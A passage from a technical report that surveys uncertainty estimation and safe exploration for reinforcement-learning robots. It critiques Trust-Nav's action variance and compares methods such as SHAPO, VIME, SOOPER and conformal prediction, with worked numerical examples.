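The local uncertainty ν reflects how little the agent knows about the reward and next state for this action. The average is over the next states and actions the agent expects under its policy.

Suppose the local uncertainty is 100 at a glass door and 1 everywhere else. From the corridor, the robot has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the door and otherwise enters a familiar room. The episode ends in either place. The uncertainty in the corridor is then 1 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 21.8, which would give the robot a warning before the door came into view. Trust-Nav computes its action variance from the current image, so the variance does not include uncertainty at later states in this way.

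O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that *u* is never smaller than the true posterior variance of *Q*, assuming that mean rewards have known limits and that the agent never returns to the same state within an episode. Treating each time step as a separate state satisfies the second condition. The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations exaggerates uncertainty over long routes. If one action leads to a single uncertain reward and another leads to ten smaller ones whose total is equally uncertain, adding standard deviations makes the second action look about 3.2 times as uncertain.

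The proven bound can be far too high. One part of ν is multiplied by the square of the largest possible return, which in the proof is the number of steps times the largest reward. With Trust-Nav's collision penalty of 100 and episodes of 100 steps, that square is 100 million. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore used simpler estimates of ν. Their method beat epsilon-greedy exploration on 51 of 57 Atari games. This shows that *u* can guide exploration, but not that its scale is right for estimating collision risk.

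#### PAC-Bayes critics

PAC-Bayes bounds can also apply to the critic. *PAC-Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic Learning* (2023) uses a critic whose probabilistic layers have learned variances. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2024) instead uses ten critics and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The first term of its training loss pulls each critic towards its own target, the second pulls all of them towards a shared target, and the third pushes them apart so that they do not converge on the same answer.

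The method did best when rewards were delayed. On a simulated four-legged robot that earned nothing for moving forward until it had travelled a set distance, the method scored 4,513, compared with 2,051 for the best alternative. With ordinary, frequent rewards, it scored 2,372 on a simulated humanoid, where another method scored 5,144.

The third part of the loss also affects what disagreement among the critics means. On the last move of an episode, all ten critics have the same target. If the discount is 0.99 and the prior variance is 1, and we ignore the random masks that hide some data from each critic, the loss is lowest when the critics' predictions have a variance of about 1.1. More visits to that state do not change this value, so some disagreement remains even where the agent has plenty of experience. Tasdighi and colleagues say their main concern is the algorithm, not tight guarantees.

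Zitouni and colleagues put the distribution on the policy's weights and updated it periodically. They found that each update could change the policy so much that the critic's predictions no longer matched it, and performance dropped sharply before recovering. They solved this by freezing the policy after each update and retraining the critic on 256 policies drawn from the new distribution. Trust-Nav has no such step, and its critic learns about other plausible policies only from the actions the robot samples.

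#### Pessimism about randomness

*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, from January 2026, uses a single critic that predicts both a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation covers randomness over one step, including the effects of the policy's own changes. The learning target then becomes

*r* + γ[mean − *b* × standard deviation]

plus the entropy bonus. The designer chooses *b*, the degree of pessimism, and the policy update uses the same penalty. In the earlier example, the robot earned 1 point and the critic predicted 41 from its new position. If the critic's standard deviation is 5 and *b* is 0.25, the target falls from 41.59 to 40.35, and the TD error from 1.59 to 0.35. The penalty corrects a common fault in critics, which tend to overestimate values because the policy seeks out actions whose values happen to be too high.

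On eight of nine simulated tasks, this method beat an otherwise similar one that used the lower of two critics' predictions. But the best value of *b* varied widely between tasks. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 roughly tripled the score on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and turned a good score on a moon landing task into a negative one. In a navigation task with a danger zone, more pessimistic agents went around the zone instead of through it, though each setting had only one training run.

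The penalty applies to randomness but not to lack of experience, so that agents will still visit the unfamiliar states they need to learn from. That may suit a simulator, but it would not protect a real robot from a glass door it has never encountered. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains separate critics and policies for the task and for exploring what the agent does not know.

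### Pessimism about the policy's own weights

A policy update can also allow for uncertainty in the policy's weights without estimating a distribution over them. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, do this by asking how the policy would perform if its weights were slightly wrong in the most harmful direction. Their objective is the reward minus a weighted cost for unsafe events. Each update has three steps:

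1. Compute the gradient *g* of the objective at the current weights.
2. Find the small change in the weights that lowers the objective most, and compute a new gradient there.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

The harmful change in step 2 is

−√(2*d* / (*g*ᵀ*F*⁻¹*g*)) × *F*⁻¹*g*

where *d* limits how much the distribution of actions may change, measured by KL divergence. The Fisher matrix *F* describes how sensitive that distribution is to each weight in the states that the policy visits.

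Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results of their formula with *d* = 0.005 for actions that turned out 10 points better or worse than average.

| Distance from the mean | Outcome | Size of ordinary gradient | Size of SHAPO gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 worse | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 better | 5 | 5.7 |
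| 3 | 10 worse | 30 | 39 |
| 3 | 10 better | 30 | 23 |

SHAPO gives more weight to rare actions that went badly and less to rare actions that went well, so a lucky shortcut past an obstacle would change the policy less than a rare collision would. It does the opposite for common actions, but the effect is smaller.

The link to epistemic uncertainty depends on assuming that uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian with covariance *F*⁻¹/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent samples. Under that assumption, SHAPO's altered weights are the most probable ones that put the return at or below a chosen percentile. For the 5th percentile, *d* should be 1.35/*n* and therefore shrink as data accumulate.

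In most experiments, Mani and colleagues kept *d* constant because successive moves are correlated, which makes *n* hard to estimate. A value of 0.005 corresponds to the 5th percentile after about 270 independent samples and to roughly the 0.1th percentile after 1,000. With *d* constant, the method therefore becomes more pessimistic as the agent learns, whereas one might expect a measure of inexperience to make it less so. They also tested a version in which *d* shrank with the number of moves, and both versions did better than the original algorithm.

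SHAPO was added to several established safe-learning algorithms and tested on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Two tasks involved reaching goals or pressing buttons while avoiding hazards, and in the other two a robot had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both in every comparison. It also reduced the cost of the worst episodes more consistently than the original algorithms. For the four-legged running robot, this reduction appeared at the 95th percentile of cost per episode. For the two-legged robot, it appeared only at the 80th percentile, while the 95th stayed near one fall per episode.

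The comparison gave SHAPO an advantage because Mani and colleagues tuned its two extra settings but kept the original algorithms' settings fixed. Accidents became less frequent but did not stop.

In a further test, using SHAPO to make only the policy pessimistic made training much safer. A similar change to only the critic did not make exploration safer and sometimes raised the cost, because the critic's squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Using both changes worked best.

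SHAPO accounts only for situations that occur in training. Its objective averages over the states that the current policy visits, so if none of them includes a glass door, the robot's behavior at one does not affect the harmful change in step 2. The finished policy also provides no uncertainty estimate, so a robot trained this way would need a separate warning signal.

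## How uncertainty directs exploration, and where this conflicts with safety

Suppose a robot in training reaches a doorway it has never been through. It estimates a return of 40 points for staying in the familiar corridor and 38 for going through the doorway, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A common way to explore is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate, which favors poorly known options. A cautious robot subtracts it instead. With a multiple of 1, adding gives 41 for the corridor and 43 for the doorway, so the robot goes through. Subtracting gives 39 and 33, so it stays in the corridor.

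| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Explorer's score | Cautious robot's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar corridor | 40 | 1 | 41 | 39 |
| Unknown doorway | 38 | 5 | 43 | 33 |

The explorer and the cautious robot have the same estimates, but the explorer goes through the doorway and the cautious robot stays away. If there is a glass pane in the doorway, the explorer drives into it. The cautious robot's estimate stays at 38 for as long as it keeps away, so it never discovers a route worth 60 points if the doorway leads to one.

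The standard deviation in this example describes the return. A bonus based on Trust-Nav's action variance would instead be another entropy bonus, because the robot could earn it anywhere by widening its distribution of actions. Trust-Nav has no such bonus, so its action variance affects exploration only by making the choice of actions more random.

### Following one sampled policy

Thompson sampling needs no exploration bonus. The robot draws one policy from its distribution over policies and follows it for a whole run. Suppose 20 per cent of the plausible policies go through the doorway, which takes ten moves that the other policies would not make. With Thompson sampling, the robot gets through in one run out of five. If it instead chose at random at every step, with a 20 per cent chance of the right move each time, it would get through about once in ten million attempts.

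Bockrath and colleagues' Trust-Nav makes a fresh choice at every step. It would be easy to use Thompson sampling instead, drawing one set of weights per run from the fitted distribution. Each step would then need only an ordinary pass through the network. But Thompson sampling works well only if the distribution narrows with experience, and nothing in Trust-Nav's loss ensures this. The robot might therefore try the worse of two routes as often after 10,000 episodes as after 100.

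Even with exact beliefs, Thompson sampling does not account for danger. Suppose a robot believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a doorway is open and an 80 per cent chance that a glass pane blocks it. The robot will still drive at the doorway in one run out of five. If its beliefs match the facts, four out of five of those attempts will end in a collision, so the chance of a crash on the first run is 16 per cent.

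### Rewarding information about the world

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, reward the robot for what it learns about how the world responds to its actions. Their method trains a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action. This network has an independent Gaussian for each weight, like a variational policy, but it models the robot's surroundings instead of choosing actions. The reward for a move becomes

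*r* + η × KL(belief after the move, belief before it)

where η sets how strongly the robot seeks information. The KL divergence measures how far the move's outcome shifts the distribution over the prediction network's weights.

This avoids the earlier problem, where simpler bonuses can keep drawing the robot back to the noisy, badly lit hallway. Suppose the robot is learning a single quantity with a prior variance of 1, such as how far it rolls on a new floor. The table compares the expected bonus for one more measurement with a bonus equal to the squared prediction error, for noise variances of 1 and 100.

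| Earlier measurements | Information, noise 1 | Information, noise 100 | Squared error, noise 1 | Squared error, noise 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.0050 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.0045 | 1.1 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0025 | 1.0 | 100.5 |

A robot that explores where its prediction error is highest will keep returning to noisy places. If it instead explores where it expects to gain the most information, it will start with quieter places, where it can learn more, and will have less reason to return to them as it learns.

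Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks where the agent receives no reward until it succeeds, such as driving a simulated car out of a valley or moving a simulated runner forward by more than five units. Agents that explored by adding Gaussian noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and VIME did significantly better.

VIME divides each KL divergence by a typical value from recent runs, so the size of its bonus does not measure how much remains to be learned. If every move in a well-known building shifts the beliefs by a KL divergence of only 0.0005, each move still gets a bonus of about η. The bonus ranks moves within one stage of training, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether the robot had learned enough to be safe.

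VIME also rewards accidents that are informative. In the example with a noise variance of 1, a first measurement that matches the prediction gives a KL divergence of 0.10, and one that is 4 units off gives 2.1. A robot that expects to roll forward but hits a pane of glass learns a lot from the collision. Whether the bonus outweighs the penalty for the collision depends on η.

### Trust-Nav's reward for a precise map

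Trust-Nav's exploration bonus comes from uncertainty about the robot's position and map. A robot in an unknown building has to draw a map and work out its own position on it at the same time, a task that engineers call simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The result includes a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the variances along the axes of the ellipsoid that describes the uncertainty. The D-optimality criterion summarises them by their geometric mean:

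*f* = (*e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If the eigenvalues are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, *f* is about 0.025. If the map then improves until all three are 0.01, *f* falls to 0.01.

A designer could reward the robot for a high *f*, which would send it to places where it is poorly localised, or for a low *f*, which would reward it for having a precise map. Bockrath and colleagues describe their bonus as an additional reward for exploring unmapped areas, which suggests the first. But their published formula for the bonus is

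tanh(ζ / *f*)

where ζ is a scale factor and tanh keeps the bonus below 1. The bonus therefore rises as uncertainty falls. The table compares it with a bonus that rises with uncertainty, using scale factors chosen to give similar values.

| Bonus | Before the map improves (*f* = 0.025) | After (*f* = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust-Nav's form, tanh(0.01/*f*) | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Opposite form, tanh(40*f*) | 0.76 | 0.38 |

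Placed and Castellanos (2020) had already used almost the same reward formula in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Active SLAM*, with a turning penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.1. They describe the uncertainty term as inversely proportional to a measure of the covariance.

At an unknown doorway, this bonus initially discourages exploration. Placed and Castellanos point out that position uncertainty grows while a robot moves through new territory. It drops when the robot recognises a place it has been before and corrects its accumulated errors, which is called closing a loop. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 0.76 per move in a well-mapped room, and going through the doorway reduces this to 0.38 until it closes a loop. Even if the map is perfect from then on, the bonus can rise only to 1. With Trust-Nav's discount of 0.95, the detour pays off only if it takes nine moves or fewer. With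 ζ at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the limit is 54 moves. The choice of ζ, which Bockrath and colleagues describe as task-dependent, therefore affects how far the robot will explore. (The point for each step forward may also draw it into a long, open corridor.)

The bonus encouraged exploration in Placed and Castellanos' experiments. They trained a simulated TurtleBot in a simple maze and tested it in two others. In the hardest maze, which had dead ends and a fork, a robot trained with the bonus sometimes saw more than 95 per cent of the map, which robots trained without it never did. Its *f* was also 34 per cent lower. This maze contained loops, so exploring it could reduce the robot's uncertainty, whereas exploring a long corridor without loops would not.

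A low *f* can also be misleading. For example, if the robot is very sure of its heading but not of its position, the eigenvalues might be 0.04, 0.04 and 0.000001. Then *f* is 0.0012 and the bonus is practically 1. A precise map can also lack a glass pane that the laser passed through.

The bonus hardly affects how the robot weighs a collision, because the robot earns it for turning as well as for moving forward. The collision probability at which it should turn therefore stays at about 1.1 per cent. The trained policy does not need to compute the bonus. *Beyond the Frontiers of Active SLAM* (Placed Perales, 2024) describes this as an advantage, since it moves the computationally demanding calculation of uncertainty into training.

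### Exploring within a cost limit

None of these methods limits how often the robot crashes while it explores. Proofs of safe exploration do set a limit, and they rest on an assumption about the robot's model of its own motion. For every state *s* and action *a*, the model gives a predicted next state μ(*s*, *a*) and an uncertainty σ(*s*, *a*). The true next state, apart from random noise, is *f*(*s*, *a*), where *f* now stands for the robot's real dynamics. The assumption is

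|*f*(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *a*)| ≤ *k* × σ(*s*, *a*)

for some known multiple *k*. For example, suppose the model predicts that a step forward covers 20 centimetres, with an uncertainty of 1 centimetre, and *k* is 3. The true distance must then be between 17 and 23 centimetres. If the robot rolls 26 centimetres on a wet floor, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. The bound has to hold for all states and actions at once, with high probability. A model that is right in 99 per cent of situations does not satisfy it if the remaining 1 per cent includes the doorway.

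Wendl and colleagues use this assumption in a method called SOOPER. The robot starts with a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or recorded data, and a budget *d* for the cost it may incur in an episode. Before each move that the learned policy proposes, the robot checks whether

cost so far + expected future cost + λ × accumulated uncertainty < *d*

The expected cost and the uncertainty are discounted sums, calculated for making the proposed move and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot makes the move. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy, and in the proof it keeps to that policy for the rest of the episode. The table below shows three decisions with a budget of 1 and λ = 2, ignoring discounting.

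| Proposed move | Cost so far | Expected future cost | Accumulated uncertainty | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the corridor | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | Make the move |
| Through the doorway | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.1 | Switch to the cautious policy |
| Through the doorway, after more data | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | Make the move |

The robot can become less uncertain about this doorway without going through it, because the extra data can come from similar floors and doorways.

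SOOPER also uses the same uncertainty to encourage exploration. Between episodes, the policy trains inside the learned model with a bonus proportional to σ. A simulated run ends wherever the real robot would switch to the cautious policy, and the policy in training then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from there. It therefore learns to seek out uncertain places it can reach without triggering the switch. This makes the conflict at the doorway manageable, because uncertainty is rewarded during planning but penalized when the robot acts.

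#### What the proof requires

Besides the bound on model error, Wendl and colleagues assume that:

- the random noise in the robot's motion is Gaussian and independent from step to step
- the motion, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast
- the cautious policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start
- from any state, the cautious policy costs no more than the best safe policy would.

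Under these assumptions, every training episode meets the limit on expected cost with high probability, a guarantee SHAPO does not provide. Wendl and colleagues also prove that the total reward lost, compared with always using the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the robot does not stay overly cautious indefinitely.

How often the robot is allowed to crash depends on the budget. If a collision counts as 100 against an average budget of 1 per episode, the robot is allowed to crash in up to 1 per cent of episodes.

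The value the proof gives for λ can also be very large. For a state with three dimensions, a discount of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1, *k* = 2 and motion noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is about 5,400. The doorway's uncertainty of 0.3 would then add about 1,600 to the total, against a budget of 1, so the robot would hardly ever leave the cautious policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting. They also estimate σ from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, which does not guarantee that a known multiple of σ covers the true error.

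#### What happened in the experiments

SOOPER still did well in experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test conditions, then let SOOPER continue learning under the test conditions. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks, and performed at least as well as any other method that met the limit. They measured cost as an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when they added random disturbances to the actions, although these were not the Gaussian noise that the proof assumes.

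A real remote-controlled car was then trained to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre increased with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch had a lower cost than a fast collision. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the cost limit and eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

The cautious policy can help a robot learn as well as prevent accidents. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues compared it with a simple backup that only braked. Both kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking backup. For example, stopping at every unfamiliar doorway keeps a robot safe there but doesn't help it find another way to its goal.

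### Measuring danger from nearby

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) assume that the robot knows how it moves, including how often it slips, but not which places are dangerous. Each place has a danger value, such as the steepness of a crater, and is unsafe if that value exceeds a threshold. The robot measures the danger where it stands, and a Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for it everywhere else.

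Suppose the threshold is 4, and the estimate for the doorway is 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Allowing two standard deviations either side of the estimate gives a range of 1 to 5. The doorway might be safe, so it is worth investigating, but the robot must not enter yet because the upper limit is above the threshold. It first measures the danger at a nearby place that is certainly safe but whose exact danger value is still uncertain. Once the standard deviation at the doorway falls to 0.5, with the mean still at 3, the upper limit drops to the threshold of 4 and the robot may enter.

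The robot must also be able to reach a place and return from it. The method allows a move only if every place the robot might end up, even if it slips, is safe and has a return path that avoids unsafe places.

Shinde and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that ignores slipping. They added a check on the robot's next intended position to the earlier method. In the first test, the robot had to cross a grid with hazards. Its intended move succeeded only 35 per cent of the time; otherwise, it slipped diagonally. In other tests, the robot moved through continuous space, or a simulated arm pushed past objects of unknown weight without tipping them too far.

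| Test | Runs | Reached the goal safely | Safety violations | Violations with the earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 80 | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Continuous space | 425 | 70% | 7% | 50% |
| Continuous space, relaxing caution when stuck | 425 | 88% | 10% | 51% |
| Pushing objects, lower assumed randomness | 55 | 82% | 4% | 51% |
| Pushing objects, higher assumed randomness | 55 | 76% | 0% | 51% |

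The advantage over the earlier method is large, though no violations in 80 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7 per cent. In continuous space, the method no longer guarantees a way back, so the robot can get stuck. When it does, the relaxed version lowers the multiple of the standard deviation by 1 per cent at a time, down to 1.45. At 1.45, the true danger would exceed the upper limit about 7 per cent of the time, even if the Gaussian estimate were perfectly accurate.

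Shinde and colleagues attribute most of their method's violations in continuous space to poorly chosen settings in the Gaussian process. One of these is the length scale, which sets the distance over which a measurement informs predictions about other places. If it is too long, the standard deviation shrinks too quickly and the robot enters dangerous places. The method's calculations were the same in these runs, but the uncertainty estimates they relied on were too small.

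This method would have particular difficulty with a glass door because it assumes that danger changes gradually. If the robot judged danger from its camera's distance measurements, and the camera measured the distance to objects behind the glass instead of to the glass itself, the path would look safe all the way to the door.

### Why action variance does not provide the bound

SOOPER's proofs need a bound on the error in the predicted next state, and Safe Stochastic Explorer's need one on the error in the estimated danger. Trust-Nav's policy predicts neither, so it has no predicted motion μ(*s*, *a*) whose error could be bounded.

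Uncertainty about the action can also vary independently of uncertainty about the surroundings. A controller that always drives forward has zero action variance, even on a slippery floor. In front of the pillar, the action variance may be high even if the robot's motion is perfectly predictable.

Multiplying the action's standard deviation by a large enough *k* would not fix this either. In the earlier one-weight example, multiplying every reward by ten reduced the standard deviation to about a third, so *k* would have to triple to cover the same error, even though the floor would be just as slippery. The policy also gives only one distribution of actions for each image, whereas SOOPER has to compare the consequences of particular moves, including those of the cautious policy.

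A variational network could provide the right kind of uncertainty if it modelled the robot's motion, as VIME's does. But VIME's network uses independent Gaussians, which can be far too narrow in gaps between training examples, so its uncertainty might not cover the true error at an unfamiliar doorway. Engineers can check this by comparing where the network predicts each move will take the robot with where it ends up, but they have no measured value to compare a policy's action with.

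## Testing an uncertainty estimate and correcting it

Suppose a robot estimates its collision risk as 1 per cent in corridors and 5 per cent at doorways, but it collides in 4 per cent of corridors and 20 per cent of doorways. It ranks the two places correctly but understates both risks fourfold. Turning scores better than moving forward under Trust-Nav's rewards once the collision risk reaches about 1.1 per cent. The robot's estimate for corridors is just below that, so it would keep driving, even though moving forward there loses about 3 points on average and turning would lose only 0.1.

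### Calibration, coverage and discrimination

The robot's estimates are poorly calibrated because the predicted probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. A common measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we group predictions with similar probabilities, find the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the gap is 3 percentage points over 900 corridor passes and 15 over 100 doorway passes, the error is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 points.

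Discrimination is how well a score ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. The AUC measures it here too, as the probability that a random collision has a higher score than a random safe passage, with ties counting as half. The robot's AUC is 0.64, well below 1, because 36 of the 56 collisions happen in corridors, which are far more common. Multiplying every estimate by four would remove the calibration error and leave the AUC at 0.64. A robot that estimated the overall collision rate of 5.6 per cent everywhere would have no calibration error, but its AUC would be 0.5. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require forecasts to be sharp as well as calibrated, with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows.

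For a quantity such as distance, the test is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. For 90 per cent intervals, coverage should be 90 per cent. Because coverage is an average, it can hide failures in particular conditions. Suppose a motion model's intervals contain the true distance on 98 per cent of dry-floor steps and 18 per cent of wet-floor steps. If a tenth of the steps are on wet floors, overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent, even though the intervals are nearly useless where the robot slips.

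### What to compare a policy's variance with

There is no correct action to check a policy's variance against, but if the policy imitates people, its variance can be checked against the actions they demonstrated. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) multiplies all of a policy's standard deviations by one factor, chosen to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. If demonstrated actions typically lie two standard deviations from a Gaussian policy's mean, the factor is 2. This calibration does not take success rates into account. If demonstrators pass the pillar on both sides, a wide spread of actions there is well calibrated but does not indicate danger. Trust-Nav has no demonstrations, so it can't be calibrated this way.

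An engineer can instead test the variance against an outcome, such as a collision within the next five seconds. This means recording the variance at every step, marking the steps that came less than five seconds before a collision, and checking whether the variance was higher there. A half-second window may leave too little time to brake, while a one-minute window would mark a lot of ordinary driving as dangerous. The robot must not act on the variance during the test, because if it slows down and thereby avoids a collision, a correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

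In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) define the outcome as a total, such as the reward collected by a fixed time, and the user chooses an acceptable range for it. At every step, the system estimates the probability that the final total will fall in that range and alerts the user if the probability drops below a chosen level, such as 99 per cent. This method gives a probability of success, which a variance does not, but it applies only to a fixed policy.

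### Rank correlation in flow-based policies

Much of the recent work on testing uncertainty concerns large policies that follow written instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Many of these policies are flow-based, which means they start from random noise and move it step by step towards a plausible action, using a learned velocity field to determine each step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of such a policy on the same data in different orders and used the difference between their velocity fields as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

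They test what they call calibration by ranking tasks by uncertainty and by success rate and computing the correlation between the two rankings. On ten simulated household tasks, the correlation was 0.71 for a policy called SmolVLA and 0.53 and 0.44 for two others (with the sign reversed, so that 1 means success always falls as uncertainty rises). In this report's terms, the test measures discrimination between tasks. Multiplying every uncertainty by a thousand would not change the correlation, and three tasks with success rates of 90, 60 and 30 per cent could give the same correlation as three with rates of 99, 98 and 97. The test therefore can't show how likely failure is at a given level of uncertainty.

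It also doesn't show whether the score can pick out the dangerous situations within a task. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the experiment with SmolVLA and found a similar correlation, 0.75. But the number of training demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82. At the start of the experiment, the policy had trained on three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of attempts at those and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would give a high correlation.

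Within a single task, the disagreement between the two copies hardly predicted failure, with an AUC of 0.55. The best score that Keller and colleagues tried reached 0.61. This was partly due to chance, since after some further training, 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed at the start could predict. But the scores also failed to reflect some predictable differences. When Keller and colleagues used them to decide which starting positions to hand over to a stronger policy, the best score achieved 11 per cent of the possible gain over random choice within tasks, while using the result of one earlier attempt by each policy achieved 27 per cent.

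The same disagreement was very good at detecting changes to the input: in a separate test, with policies trained on all ten tasks, it distinguished strongly reworded instructions from the originals with an AUC of 0.95. Detecting a disturbance is evidently much easier than predicting a failure, so success at detecting disturbances is weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate can predict failures.

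The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when it detects both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions, because each also occurs in successful runs.

### When danger is rare

Even an uncertainty score that separates dangerous steps from safe ones well can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous steps are rare. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous, and its alarm goes off on 90 per cent of the dangerous steps and 5 per cent of the safe ones. It would give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

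| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous steps | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe steps | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (15 per cent) are real. If dangerous steps were a tenth as common, the share would be under 2 per cent. To make half the alarms real without missing more danger, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Overall accuracy does not help in choosing an alarm, because an alarm that never went off would be right on 99 per cent of steps, compared with 95 per cent for this one.

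Whether 15 per cent is acceptable depends on what the robot does at each alarm. Under Trust-Nav's rewards, turning instead of moving forward loses 1.1 points, so the false alarms would lose about 545 points in total. If moving forward on a dangerous step always caused a collision, the true alarms would prevent a loss of about 9,000 points. But if the robot stopped and waited for a person at every alarm, it would stop about once every 17 steps.

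The danger from the 10 missed steps also depends on when they occur. Suppose the 100 dangerous steps come from ten approaches to a wall, each lasting ten steps. If the alarm misses the first step of each approach, the robot still has nine steps to react. If it misses all ten steps of one approach, the robot crashes without warning. A useful test would therefore also count how many collisions had a warning early enough for the robot to stop.

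Römer and colleagues tested their score as an alarm on simulated and real robots. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72 per cent across the experiments. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two shares, failures caught and successful runs without a false alarm, so rare failures do not distort it. The alarm stayed silent in 81 per cent of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 63 per cent of failures if both figures cover the same runs. Two alarms based only on detecting unfamiliar observations stayed silent in just 58 and 54 per cent of successful runs, because harmless changes, such as a new object in the background, set them off. If one run in twenty failed in ordinary use, about 15 per cent of the warnings from Römer and colleagues' alarm would be correct.

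### Recalibration on held-out data

If an estimate ranks situations well but has the wrong scale, engineers can correct the scale with data that they kept out of training. Malik and colleagues do this for models that predict how the world responds to an action. After each round of experience they:

1. split the data into a training set and a calibration set
2. train the model on the training set
3. compare the model's stated probabilities with observed frequencies in the calibration set
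4. fit a function that converts the first into the second.

Suppose a model predicts how far a robot will roll, and the true distance falls below the model's 90th percentile in only 75 per cent of held-out cases. The corrected model uses the original 90th percentile as its 75th and sets its new 90th percentile at a longer distance.

Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on stock control for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network with dropout predicted sales, and a planner used the predictions to decide how much to order. Without recalibration, the planner ordered too little, wasting 1.0 per cent of items but running out of stock for 5.4 per cent. With recalibration, it wasted 2.2 per cent and ran out for 2.8 per cent. The total of wasted and missing items fell from 20,506 to 16,793, which is a fall of 18 per cent, although Malik and colleagues give the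 improvement as 14 per cent. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, an agent with a recalibrated motion model needed half as much experience as the best earlier method to reach near-optimal performance.

The gain from recalibration depends on how wrong the model was. In another experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among several options whose rewards it had to learn. Recalibration made practically no difference when the data matched the model's assumptions. On one real data set, it nearly tripled the reward, from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that planning with an uncalibrated model may still work well if the model ranks the robot's options correctly.

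An engineer could recalibrate a policy's action variance in the same way, with collisions as the outcome. If the variance lay between 0.3 and 0.4 on 2,000 held-out steps, and 40 of these came shortly before a collision, a variance in that range would mean a collision risk of about 2 per cent. The variance could then be read as a risk, but this requires a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk in a given range is below 1.1 per cent, the engineer needs about 270 independent trials in that range without a collision. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so each step can't be counted as a separate trial.

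Recalibration can't add information. It leaves the ranking of steps unchanged when higher variances always get higher risks. If the variance hardly distinguishes dangerous steps from safe ones, the calibrated risks will all be close to the average collision rate, and they will be of almost no use to the robot in deciding when to turn.

### Conformal prediction

Recalibration becomes accurate only as the data accumulate. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee with a fixed, fairly small number of calibration cases, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose a robot has a model of its motion and completes 99 calibration episodes. The engineer gives each episode a score, such as the largest gap between the robot's predicted and actual position. For an error target of 10 per cent, the threshold is the score with rank

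⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10)⌉ = 90

when the scores run from smallest to largest (the brackets mean rounding up). If the 90th smallest score is 12 centimetres, then in a new episode the robot will stay within 12 centimetres of its predicted positions with a probability of at least 90 per cent. A planner that keeps this distance from obstacles, in addition to the robot's own width, will avoid them at least that often.

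The proof, which Guyer and Dietterich set out, uses the rank of the new episode's score among all 100 scores, its own and the 99 others. If nothing distinguishes the new episode from the rest and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent probability of being among the 90 smallest.

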